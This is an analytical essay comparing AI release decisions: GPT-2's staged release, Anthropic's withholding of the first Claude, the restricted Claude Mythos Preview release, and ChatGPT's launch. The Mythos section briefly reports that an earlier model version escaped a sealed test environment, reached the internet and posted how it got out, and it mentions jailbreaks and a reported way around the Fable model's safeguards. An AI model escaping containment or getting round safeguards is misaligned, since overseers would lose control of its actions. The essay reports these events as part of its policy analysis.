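Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. According to its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), it decided to use the model for safety research rather than offer it to the public, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it tried to be careful about demonstrating its best models, even when it published nothing about how they worked. A demonstration shows rivals what is possible, and OpenAI had given a famous one in 2019 with the unicorn story.

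Anthropic's fear in 2022 was therefore different from the one OpenAI described in 2019, which was that people would use GPT-2 to deceive others. Amodei described Anthropic's worry in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called this a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were while the public could not.

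OpenAI's research on GPT-2, such as surveys of readers and searches of extremist forums, would not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release Claude in 2022, because a harmless model can start a race between AI companies as easily as a dangerous one. Anthropic had to guess how its competitors would react, and it could not test the guess without releasing the model.

Amodei gave this account more than three years after the event, and it makes him look good. But Anthropic had already published its worry about racing in 2023, when it warned in its statement of strategy that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The decision also fits Karen Hao's report that Amodei, while at OpenAI, argued for building large models quickly and releasing them later.

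The same events could also be explained by Anthropic having a model in 2022 but no product. The company was little more than a year old, and to serve the public it would have needed an interface, many servers and a way to catch abuse. TIME's 2024 profile of the company gives further safety testing as one reason for the delay, but that fits both explanations, since a model that still needs safety tests is in an ordinary sense not ready. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT came out, which seems slow for a company with a finished product but quick for one that had to build a service from nothing.

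Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision had been right, though he did not think it clear-cut. By 2026 he was surer of the commercial cost, telling Kamath that the delay had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. If so, this was the first time caution had cost any of GPT-2's signatories much money, since OpenAI had nothing to sell in February 2019. But Amodei gave up much more than he could have known at the time, because hardly anybody in the summer of 2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

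In return, he said, the world probably gained a few months. If Anthropic had set off the race by releasing Claude in the summer, the race would have started three to six months earlier. The estimate assumes that an unknown company's chatbot would have alarmed Google and OpenAI as much as ChatGPT did.

Anthropic could hold back the first Claude only until other developers released their own models, just as OpenAI could with GPT-2 in 2019. Amodei said that once somebody else had released a model and the race had begun, Anthropic could release its own. The two cases otherwise had little in common. Anthropic did not announce what it was withholding, recruit outside partners to study the model or promise a date for reviewing the decision. It therefore avoided provoking people like Connor Leahy, who copied GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had made it mysterious. But it could not set an example for other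 laboratories, because the public learned of its restraint only after it had ended.

### Mythos and software flaws

The second decision was as public as GPT-2's. On 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. It was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic said it could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make this model generally available, but that it eventually aimed to offer models of this class widely.

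Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft post describing the model as "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Jack Clark had written in his newsletter the day before the announcement that AI that is good at finding flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes", according to The Decoder. Clark, Miles Brundage and their co-authors had made the same point about flaw-finding software in their 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

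OpenAI had relied on a few striking samples and an argument about what might follow from them, whereas Anthropic published results that outsiders could partly check. In one test based on flaws in a web browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The gain was smaller on a benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, where the score rose from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent. The benchmark result looks like steady progress, but the browser test suggests that Mythos Preview had acquired an ability its predecessor barely had.

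Before describing a flaw, Anthropic reported it to the people who maintain the software and waited for them to publish a repair. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Anyone who later sees that description can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw. This was a neat way to prove that a model is dangerous without helping people misuse it, a problem OpenAI never solved in 2019.

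The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that he had looked up one of the repairs himself, in an operating system known for its security, and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old, as Anthropic had claimed. He also quoted maintainers of widely used free software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman of Linux, who said that AI-generated reports of flaws had recently gone from rubbish to real. They were describing AI tools in general rather than Mythos Preview. Their accounts make Anthropic's claims more believable, but also suggest that other models were already getting good at this work.

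Mythos Preview also posed a kind of danger that GPT-2 could not have. In a 244-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it got out. The Decoder reports that Anthropic judged the final version its best-behaved model so far but warned partners not to leave it unsupervised where a mistake would be hard to undo. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

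### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, which make devices, chips or network equipment; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

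OpenAI's four named partners in 2019 were universities that studied GPT-2, while Anthropic's were mostly companies that used Mythos Preview to repair their own products. Jeremy Howard and Hugh Zhang had argued in 2019, in different ways, that withholding GPT-2 mainly weakened the people who might defend against it. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did, addresses that complaint.

"Responsible disclosure", the phrase OpenAI had borrowed from computer security in 2019, also fits this case much better than it fitted GPT-2. Software makers can fix a flaw, and an attacker who later gets an equally good model cannot exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix.

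The value of the head start therefore depends on how fast people write and install patches. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, but it did not say there how many the partners had patched. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is patched, and a long list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to steal.

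Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic was building a group of customers for the model it restricted. OpenAI's partners used GPT-2 free of charge and could not use it commercially. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, valued at its own prices, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* puts this at five times the price of Opus.

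### The marketing charge, again

Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 of using danger as publicity, and some of them made the same accusation against the same people in 2026. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that both Amodeis and Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

Mint observed that Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests and stood to gain if people thought the model was far ahead of any other. The company had just reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because large software companies had joined the project, including Google, a direct competitor. Their participation is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the eleven partners, Google, Amazon and Microsoft,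 also offer the model to participants through their cloud services and so had a commercial reason to think well of it.

The security company AISLE raised a more specific doubt. RubicOnline, a student news site, reports that four days after the announcement AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the flaws Anthropic had described, and all eight detected them. One was the smaller of the two models whose weights OpenAI had published in August 2025, which costs about a thousandth as much per token as Mythos Preview. This shows that recognising a flaw takes less ability than Anthropic's announcement might suggest. But AISLE knew which flaws to test for. Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in very large amounts of code and then build working attacks, nearly always without human help. AISLE's test, as reported, does not address that claim.

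Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was warranted this time. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Anthropic at its word, partly because a false claim to the world's largest technology firms would have backfired quickly. His reasoning seems right about whether the ability existed, since the repairs were public and the partners could try the model themselves. It is less reassuring about how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, because the partners had less reason to investigate that.

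Marcus also claimed that Anthropic had once said it would not work on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, because they were dangerous. This contradicts Anthropic's 2023 statement of strategy, in which the company wrote that a major reason it existed was to do safety research on such models. Its caution there was about deploying and demonstrating them. His formula also doesn't fit 2022, when Anthropic withheld Claude without any scare or publicity.

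### Two months, or four

Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale in June 2026, about two months after announcing Project Glasswing. Anthropic added safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, including those about attacking software. Mythos 5 came out alongside it.

Marcus's best evidence is the speed of the release. On 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Fable 5 was on sale within ten days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a state body that tests advanced models), private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Those tests must therefore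 have been well under way when Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards.

Anthropic may have nearly finished the work and preferred not to say so, or it may have accepted a lower standard. The testers had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, but Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually. It relied on making such tricks narrow or expensive and on watching for them, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help. Anthropic had never stated how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 met the requirement Anthropic had set in April.

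According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The general release came only two months after the announcement, so he must have been counting from before April or to some point after the first launch. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when it was announced, so it existed before then.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require shutting the models down for everyone. Anthropic disabled them for all users, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up only a few minor,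 already known flaws, which other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

That defence closely resembles OpenAI's reasoning in May 2019, when it released the second GPT-2 model partly because many groups could already train an equivalent. Both companies argued that a model adds little danger if others already offer the same ability. Anthropic also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It thought this order had not come from such a process. Clark had warned two years earlier that powers given to governments over AI would be hard to take back.

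The episode showed that a company can withdraw a model it hosts. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and began switching off a product that, by its own count, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could not have withdrawn even the smallest GPT-2 the day after publishing it.

By 6 October, Anthropic had replaced its single list of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals, and Glasswing's members were in a tier called Specialized Access. All three tiers included a newer model, Mythos 5.1, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers faced.

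### Beside GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | First Claude, 2022 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Samples that alarmed staff, and the prospect of bigger models | A model ahead of anything the public could use | Thousands of serious flaws found in widely used software |
| Reason given | Fake or abusive text in large quantities | An arms race, with too little time for safety | Attackers could use the model before defenders had prepared |
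| Access | Smallest model for everyone; larger ones for research partners | No public access | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Purpose of the delay | Study misuse and debate publication norms | Safety research | Repair software and develop safeguards |
| What ended it | Little sign of misuse, and copies by other groups | A competitor's release | A model of the same class, with safeguards |

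The largest change is in how much the company knew. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) contrasted the caution of 2019, which he attributed to ignorance, with that of 2026, when the company knew exactly what its model could do. This overstates the difference a little, because Anthropic had tested what the model could do but still had to guess how much damage attackers would cause with it. But Clark had asked for this kind of improvement in his 2024 essay on GPT-2, where he wrote that strong claims need strong evidence. He also mentioned that he had helped get Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, to produce better evidence for the public. That team published the technical findings on Mythos Preview.

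Clark's essay also draws the most direct connection by any of the founders between GPT-2 and Anthropic's own models. He noticed that people, himself included, were making confident claims about models such as Claude 3, and he asked whether they were repeating the mistakes of five years earlier. He also suspected that there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, since people would have had less desire to prove the company wrong. Yet two years later Anthropic announced a powerful model it would not release. The Glasswing announcement doesn't mention GPT-2, and the comparison has come mainly from commentators. Mint writes that Amodei insisted in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare, almost exactly the case he made for Mythos Preview, but it quotes nothing he said at the time.

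Anthropic had less reason than OpenAI to fear being copied. Two students could copy GPT-2 with borrowed chips, whereas Romero guessed that only three to five companies could build a rival to Mythos Preview within a few months. If five companies each had an independent one in ten chance of releasing such a model without safeguards, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of them did. But in June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Mint worried most about laboratories, particularly Chinese ones, that publish their models' weights.

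Anthropic also kept part of the 2019 method. The forum post *Staged release* observes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2, but Anthropic did plan to start with a weaker model. It would introduce its safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and improve them there before relying on them for the stronger model. However, this would test the safeguards more than the danger, because testing a weaker model cannot show what Mythos Preview would help attackers do.

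Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that one company can push its rivals to raise their standards by raising its own. "Cameron" described a similar aim to Shevlane, saying that withholding GPT-2 was partly a symbolic act meant to change how laboratories behaved. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set industry standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

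Until such a body exists, the developer decides. OpenAI chose its own partners, judged its own evidence and never published a threshold for stopping. Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview and decided when its safeguards were good enough for general release. The UK institute and other outsiders tested the safeguards, but by Anthropic's account they had no power to block the release. The government overruled the company once, about three days after the model's public release, with an order that gave no detailed reasons.

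## Applying the GPT-2 reasoning to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nobody can know what the Amodeis and Clark would have said about it if they had still worked there. But in May 2019 OpenAI had published the considerations it weighed before releasing the second GPT-2 model, in a post Clark signed. Applying those considerations to ChatGPT can show whether they support the launch, but it is harder to tell what the result shows about the three people themselves.

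### What OpenAI put online

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview" and made it free to use. It was a chat version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained it to converse using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings to predict which replies people would prefer, and used its scores to adjust the chatbot. OpenAI's citations included a 2020 paper on this method that Dario Amodei, Radford and Wu had helped write.

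People used ChatGPT through a web page and never received the weights. A filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, though OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some that was safe. The launch post listed the model's faults, including confident wrong answers, and announced a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

ChatGPT's abilities were mostly not new. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and those models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". VentureBeat covered the launch together with text-davinci-003, a closely related GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had just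 offered to developers. Of the two, ChatGPT became famous, and it was the one with a chat window.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team first shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and roughly one in ten used it daily. In a Slack poll, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Somebody suggested a million, and others called that wildly optimistic. An account from The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may describe different bets, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, so most guesses in both were far too low. The Verge gives more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere.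 Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million in January.

### The argument inside OpenAI

Some of the team wanted to wait because GPT-4 was already in development, and OpenAI could have launched the chatbot on a much better model. The Verge reports that others wanted a more polished product, having watched other companies' bots fail. Facebook's Galactica had just gone offline after making up research. But some staff worried that competitors would release a chatbot first. According to a report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI came back to the idea in November, after alternatives had failed to catch on internally and while tools like Stable Diffusion were setting off a boom in AI.

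Two of Schulman's colleagues said he had the deciding vote. He and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The team then had two weeks. It cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the time trying to break the system, because nobody had tested its security.

Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, was still unsure about ChatGPT the night before its launch. On an OpenAI podcast (2025), Mark Chen, by then the company's chief research officer, recalled that Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said staff were still deciding that night whether to launch.

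In all these accounts, the people who hesitated worried that ChatGPT would be poor or that nobody would care. None of the accounts mentions anyone arguing that it might be too useful to propagandists, which had been the main worry about GPT-2, or that it might start a race. Success would end worries about quality, but fears about misuse and racing would have grown as more people used ChatGPT.

Fewer people also knew about the decision in advance. Fortune (2024) quotes Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as saying "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She must have meant the outside directors, since Sutskever and Altman also sat on the board. She had voted to remove Altman in 2023 and was explaining why, so she had a reason to choose damaging examples, but this claim is specific and would be easy to deny if false. Another outside director, Tasha McCauley, had commented on a draft of the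 GPT-2 announcement. The Atlantic also reports that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch.

### ChatGPT against the list of May 2019

The table applies the seven factors OpenAI listed in May 2019 to ChatGPT as it stood on launch day, without hindsight about its popularity.

| Factor in May 2019 | ChatGPT in November 2022 | What it favours |
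|---|---|---|
| How easily various users could get coherent text | Anyone with a web browser could, without programming or skill in writing prompts | Delay, or a smaller first group |
| How much a human still had to do | Less than before, though users had to check its facts | Delay, or a smaller first group |
| Whether and when others would copy and publish | Similar models on the API for almost a year; staff expected rival chatbots soon | Release |
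| Evidence of real use, and experts' inferences about hidden use | Two years of records from the API, which showed spam and abuse more than propaganda campaigns | Release |
| Proofs of concept for misuse | Testers got unwanted output, but nothing GPT-3.5 did not already produce | Release |
| Demand for beneficial uses | Unclear: a few keen testers and many indifferent ones | Neither |
| Advice from experts and other interested people | Outside groups tried to break it and trusted users gave feedback, but the outside directors did not know | Neither |

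The list omits two considerations that mattered a great deal in 2022. One is whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. OpenAI had no reason to include this in 2019, because every stage meant publishing weights permanently. The other is whether a release will make rivals hurry, which was Amodei's stated reason for holding back the first Claude. The list was about what users might do with a text generator, so it is a poor guide to how other companies might respond to one.

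### The case for launching

The launch passes the 2019 test on misuse fairly easily. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff did not think of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", since GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered it safe enough. Schulman also compared ChatGPT with the language models people already had. He thought it should be ready to release if it was better at getting facts right and on other questions of safety, and OpenAI's limited tests suggested it was a little better. OpenAI had made a very similar argument for publishing the second GPT-2 model.

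In 2019, the models that made withholding GPT-2 pointless belonged to other groups, but in 2022 ChatGPT was compared largely with OpenAI's own earlier products. OpenAI's own releases had therefore made the next one look harmless. By the same reasoning, a developer could release almost anything, as long as each model went only a little further than the last.

The case for release is considerably stronger for ChatGPT because OpenAI hosted it. OpenAI had been willing to publish the 355M model permanently on these grounds, so someone who accepted that decision would find it hard to object on misuse grounds to a chatbot that OpenAI could change or withdraw. Within weeks OpenAI was issuing updates, and its researchers began using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to the training data so that ChatGPT would learn to resist them. People who had downloaded GPT-2 never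 received such updates. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast that the company had at first shipped models rather like hardware, in rare launches that had to be right, and that since ChatGPT it had been more like software, where a developer can pull back something that doesn't work.

Another reason, according to Leike, was that it is very hard to anticipate a system's real safety problems before people use it. Misuse of the API supports this, since much of it differed from what OpenAI had feared most. In ChatGPT's first month, millions of users found problems that fifty friends and relatives could not have found, including ways to make it produce malware and songs praising rapists.

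### The case for a smaller start

The first factor on OpenAI's 2019 list was ease of use, which was almost all that ChatGPT added. In 2019 OpenAI had judged ease of use by the size of the model, but in 2022 a new interface made a nearly unchanged model usable by everyone. Anyone who took this factor seriously would have seen ChatGPT as a larger step than its benchmark scores suggested.

OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how many people would use ChatGPT, but their low guesses strengthen the case for limiting the number of users. If OpenAI really expected at most 50,000 users, it could have capped the preview at 100,000 accounts and expected to turn nobody away. The cap would have mattered only if the forecast was wrong. OpenAI already knew how to limit access, having done so with DALL-E 2 earlier the same year. With ChatGPT, it went from about 50 testers and some trusted outsiders to everybody.

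The ChatGPT team expected the launch to reach 50,000 people, a small first group compared with DALL-E 2's waiting list of up to a million. They may have believed that they were being more cautious than usual, and the words "research preview" fit that. But they had nothing in place to keep the group small if their guess turned out wrong.

The need to detect generated text is another argument for delaying ChatGPT. GPT-2's staged release was partly meant to give researchers time to build detection tools. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme for watermarking a model's output with a hidden statistical pattern that software could later look for, without making the text any worse. He had been working on the problem since the summer before ChatGPT's launch, while on leave at OpenAI. When he wrote in early 2023, OpenAI had not deployed the scheme because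 there were still pros and cons to weigh, and many schools had banned ChatGPT for fear of cheating. A delay to finish the watermark would have had a specific task and an end point, which GPT-2's nine-month staged release mostly lacked. Watermarking would also have worked better for ChatGPT than for GPT-2, because a company can watermark everything a hosted model writes, whereas anyone with a model's weights can turn the watermark off. But it would have marked only OpenAI's text, and students could have used another company's model once one appeared.

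The race is the strongest reason for delay, and it isn't on the list. The Verge reports that Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat. OpenAI could have switched the chatbot off in December, but Google's managers would still have known how much the public wanted one. Hosting a model lets its developer withdraw it from users, but doesn't undo the effect on competitors. Slower access might not have helped much either, since a million enthusiastic people joining a waiting list and posting screenshots would also have alarmed Google, though perhaps some weeks later.

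Anthropic's conduct in 2022 doesn't clearly settle how the GPT-2 reasoning applies to ChatGPT. Its rule for the first Claude was to wait until public systems had nearly caught up. ChatGPT was barely ahead of what developers could already buy from OpenAI, so judged by benchmark scores, the rule would have allowed its release. But ordinary people had seen nothing like ChatGPT, and a version of the rule based on their experience would have blocked it. The rule worked for Claude without anyone having to choose between these readings.

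Someone who still believed in the GPT-2 procedure would most likely have favoured launching ChatGPT to a limited number of people and then widening access. It is harder to justify refusing to launch it at all with the 2019 reasoning, because that refusal depends on the fear of a race, which OpenAI did not mention when explaining any of the GPT-2 decisions.

### What Amodei, Clark and others have said

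Dario Amodei has come close to passing judgement on ChatGPT's launch. In February 2026 remarks on Claude, quoted by NDTV, he blamed the start of the arms race on "someone else". He did not name ChatGPT in that sentence, but nothing else fits the date. He also did not say that ChatGPT was dangerous to its users or that OpenAI should have limited access to it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in the same conversation, he said he had doubted OpenAI's approach to responsible development.

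He was speaking as the head of OpenAI's chief rival, in a month when the two companies' quarrel was in the news. At a summit in New Delhi, he and Altman, standing side by side for a group photograph, did not join hands when everyone else did. It would have been odd for him to praise the ChatGPT launch, so the remark is weaker evidence of what he would have argued as an OpenAI executive in 2022 than its directness suggests.

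In his 2024 essay on GPT-2, Clark links products like ChatGPT to the growth of misuse, but he doesn't say whether OpenAI should have launched ChatGPT when it did. Daniela Amodei's view of the launch is as unclear as her view of GPT-2.

The best-known outside comparison of the two companies is in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner, one of its three authors, was still on OpenAI's board when it came out. *Decoding Intentions* argues that governments and companies can make others believe what they say about AI by using costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it backed down or failed to deliver. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise is more believable if breaking it would have consequences for whoever made it.

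The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" argued that ChatGPT's launch had prompted "frantic corner-cutting" in the industry, and that Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid this by delaying Claude until another company had a similar product. It classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost, which the sender of a signal goes on paying later. It judged OpenAI's publication of a system card alongside GPT-4 to be a less successful signal than the delay. Sam Altman reportedly objected to an OpenAI director publishing the comparison, and the dispute featured in accounts of his brief removal that November.

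The delay is a good example of restraint but a strange example of a signal, because Anthropic disclosed it only afterwards and had made no promise that it could have broken. Anthropic also could not have known how much revenue it was giving up. If it expected to lose little, the delay showed less willingness to sacrifice revenue than its later losses imply.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks what makes a show of good intentions reliable, and two of its questions apply directly to GPT-2. The first is how hard the signal is to fake. OpenAI really did hold back the model, so the company's signal was genuine, but an individual could sign the announcement while giving up almost nothing. The second is whether the same act means different things to different audiences. Withholding GPT-2 looked like prudence to Buck Shlegeris and like a publicity stunt to Anima Anandkumar,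 and those two readings imply different predictions about ChatGPT.

### The people who signed and stayed

The other four signatories of the GPT-2 announcement, Radford, Wu, Sutskever and Brundage, were still at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. If signing in 2019 had been a strong sign that someone would resist a quick launch, at least four people at the company should have been inclined to resist this one. Sutskever's known doubts were about the quality of ChatGPT's answers. None of the four appears in the long list of people OpenAI thanked for ChatGPT, so they may have had little to do with it. But Brundage has defended iterative deployment ever since and regards GPT-2 as an early case of it.

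Schulman's career fits the division between cautious people who left OpenAI and bold people who stayed even less well. He commented on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement, cast the deciding vote to launch ChatGPT early, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Leike, who worked on ChatGPT and defended the launch to Heaven, joined Anthropic the same year after complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Their moves show that someone could approve of the ChatGPT launch and still want to work at Anthropic.

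A calculation makes clearer how little the signatures tell us. All the numbers in it are invented, and they serve only to show how the reasoning works. Call the claim in question *extra caution*: the future Anthropic founders who signed the announcement were markedly more cautious about releasing models than the colleagues who stayed. Suppose that we start undecided, at 50 per cent. If the claim is true, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would sign. If it is false, the chance was still high, say 70 per cent, because senior staff usually sign the company's posts and the four who stayed signed this one. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

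(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56 per cent.

Now add the decision to hold back Claude in 2022. Suppose it was 60 per cent likely if the founders had this extra caution and 20 per cent likely if they did not:

(0.5625 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.2) = 0.3375 ÷ 0.4250 ≈ 79 per cent.

Nearly all of the movement comes from Claude. Signing was only about 1.3 times as likely under extra caution as without it, whereas holding back Claude was three times as likely. Other inputs give other answers:

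| Change to the invented numbers | After GPT-2 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 79% |
| Signing equally likely either way (90% and 90%) | 50% | 75% |
| Signing half as likely without extra caution (90% and 45%) | 67% | 86% |
| Claude held back partly because there was no finished product (60% and 40%) | 56% | 66% |
| Starting from 25% | 30% | 56% |
| Starting from 75% | 79% | 92% |

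Ignoring GPT-2 lowers the final figure only from 79 to 75 per cent. The starting point matters far more, and for most people it depends on their opinion of Anthropic.

The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the founders had the extra caution. For example, someone who signed in 2019 for ordinary reasons must have been no more likely than anyone else without that caution to hold back Claude in 2022. This is doubtful. Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to build quickly and release later, partly to keep a lead. Someone with that strategy might well have signed in 2019 and held back Claude in 2022 without being unusually worried about harm. If such people raise the probability of holding back Claude without extra caution from 20 to 35 per cent, the final figure drops to 69 per cent.

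The choice of evidence also matters. People cite GPT-2 and Claude because the founders held something back in those cases. But Amodei also says he took part in selling access to GPT-3. If that was 70 per cent likely given extra caution and 90 per cent likely without it, including it lowers the probability of extra caution from 79 to 75 per cent, which cancels the whole increase from GPT-2.

### From their preference to OpenAI's decision

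Extra caution in general is still not an opinion about ChatGPT. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people with extra caution would have wanted a delay or a limited launch 70 per cent of the time, and others 30 per cent of the time. With both GPT-2 and Claude as evidence, the chance that the founders would have wanted one is

0.79 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3 ≈ 62 per cent.

With GPT-2 alone it is about 53 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin.

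Even if we guessed their preference correctly, we still wouldn't know what OpenAI would have done. People inside the company did argue for waiting in November 2022 and lost to Schulman and Altman. Three more people arguing for it might have changed that, particularly if one was a vice president of research. Amodei had won a hard argument over the size of GPT-3, but Altman supported him then and would have opposed him over ChatGPT. Amodei has since described OpenAI's leaders as making the important release decisions themselves. If we give the founders a one in five chance of getting their way, the chance that OpenAI would have delayed or limited ChatGPT because of them is about 12 per cent.

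If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would also have been no Claude in 2022, and OpenAI's staff would have had one fewer rival to worry about launching a chatbot first. Some observers suspect that word of Claude had reached OpenAI and hastened ChatGPT, though nobody has confirmed it. If they are right, the founders' departure helped bring about the launch that Amodei blames for the race, and holding Claude back did less to prevent the race than he supposes. Even without Anthropic, Google would still have had strong models, and Altman would still have believed in putting AI into people's hands early.
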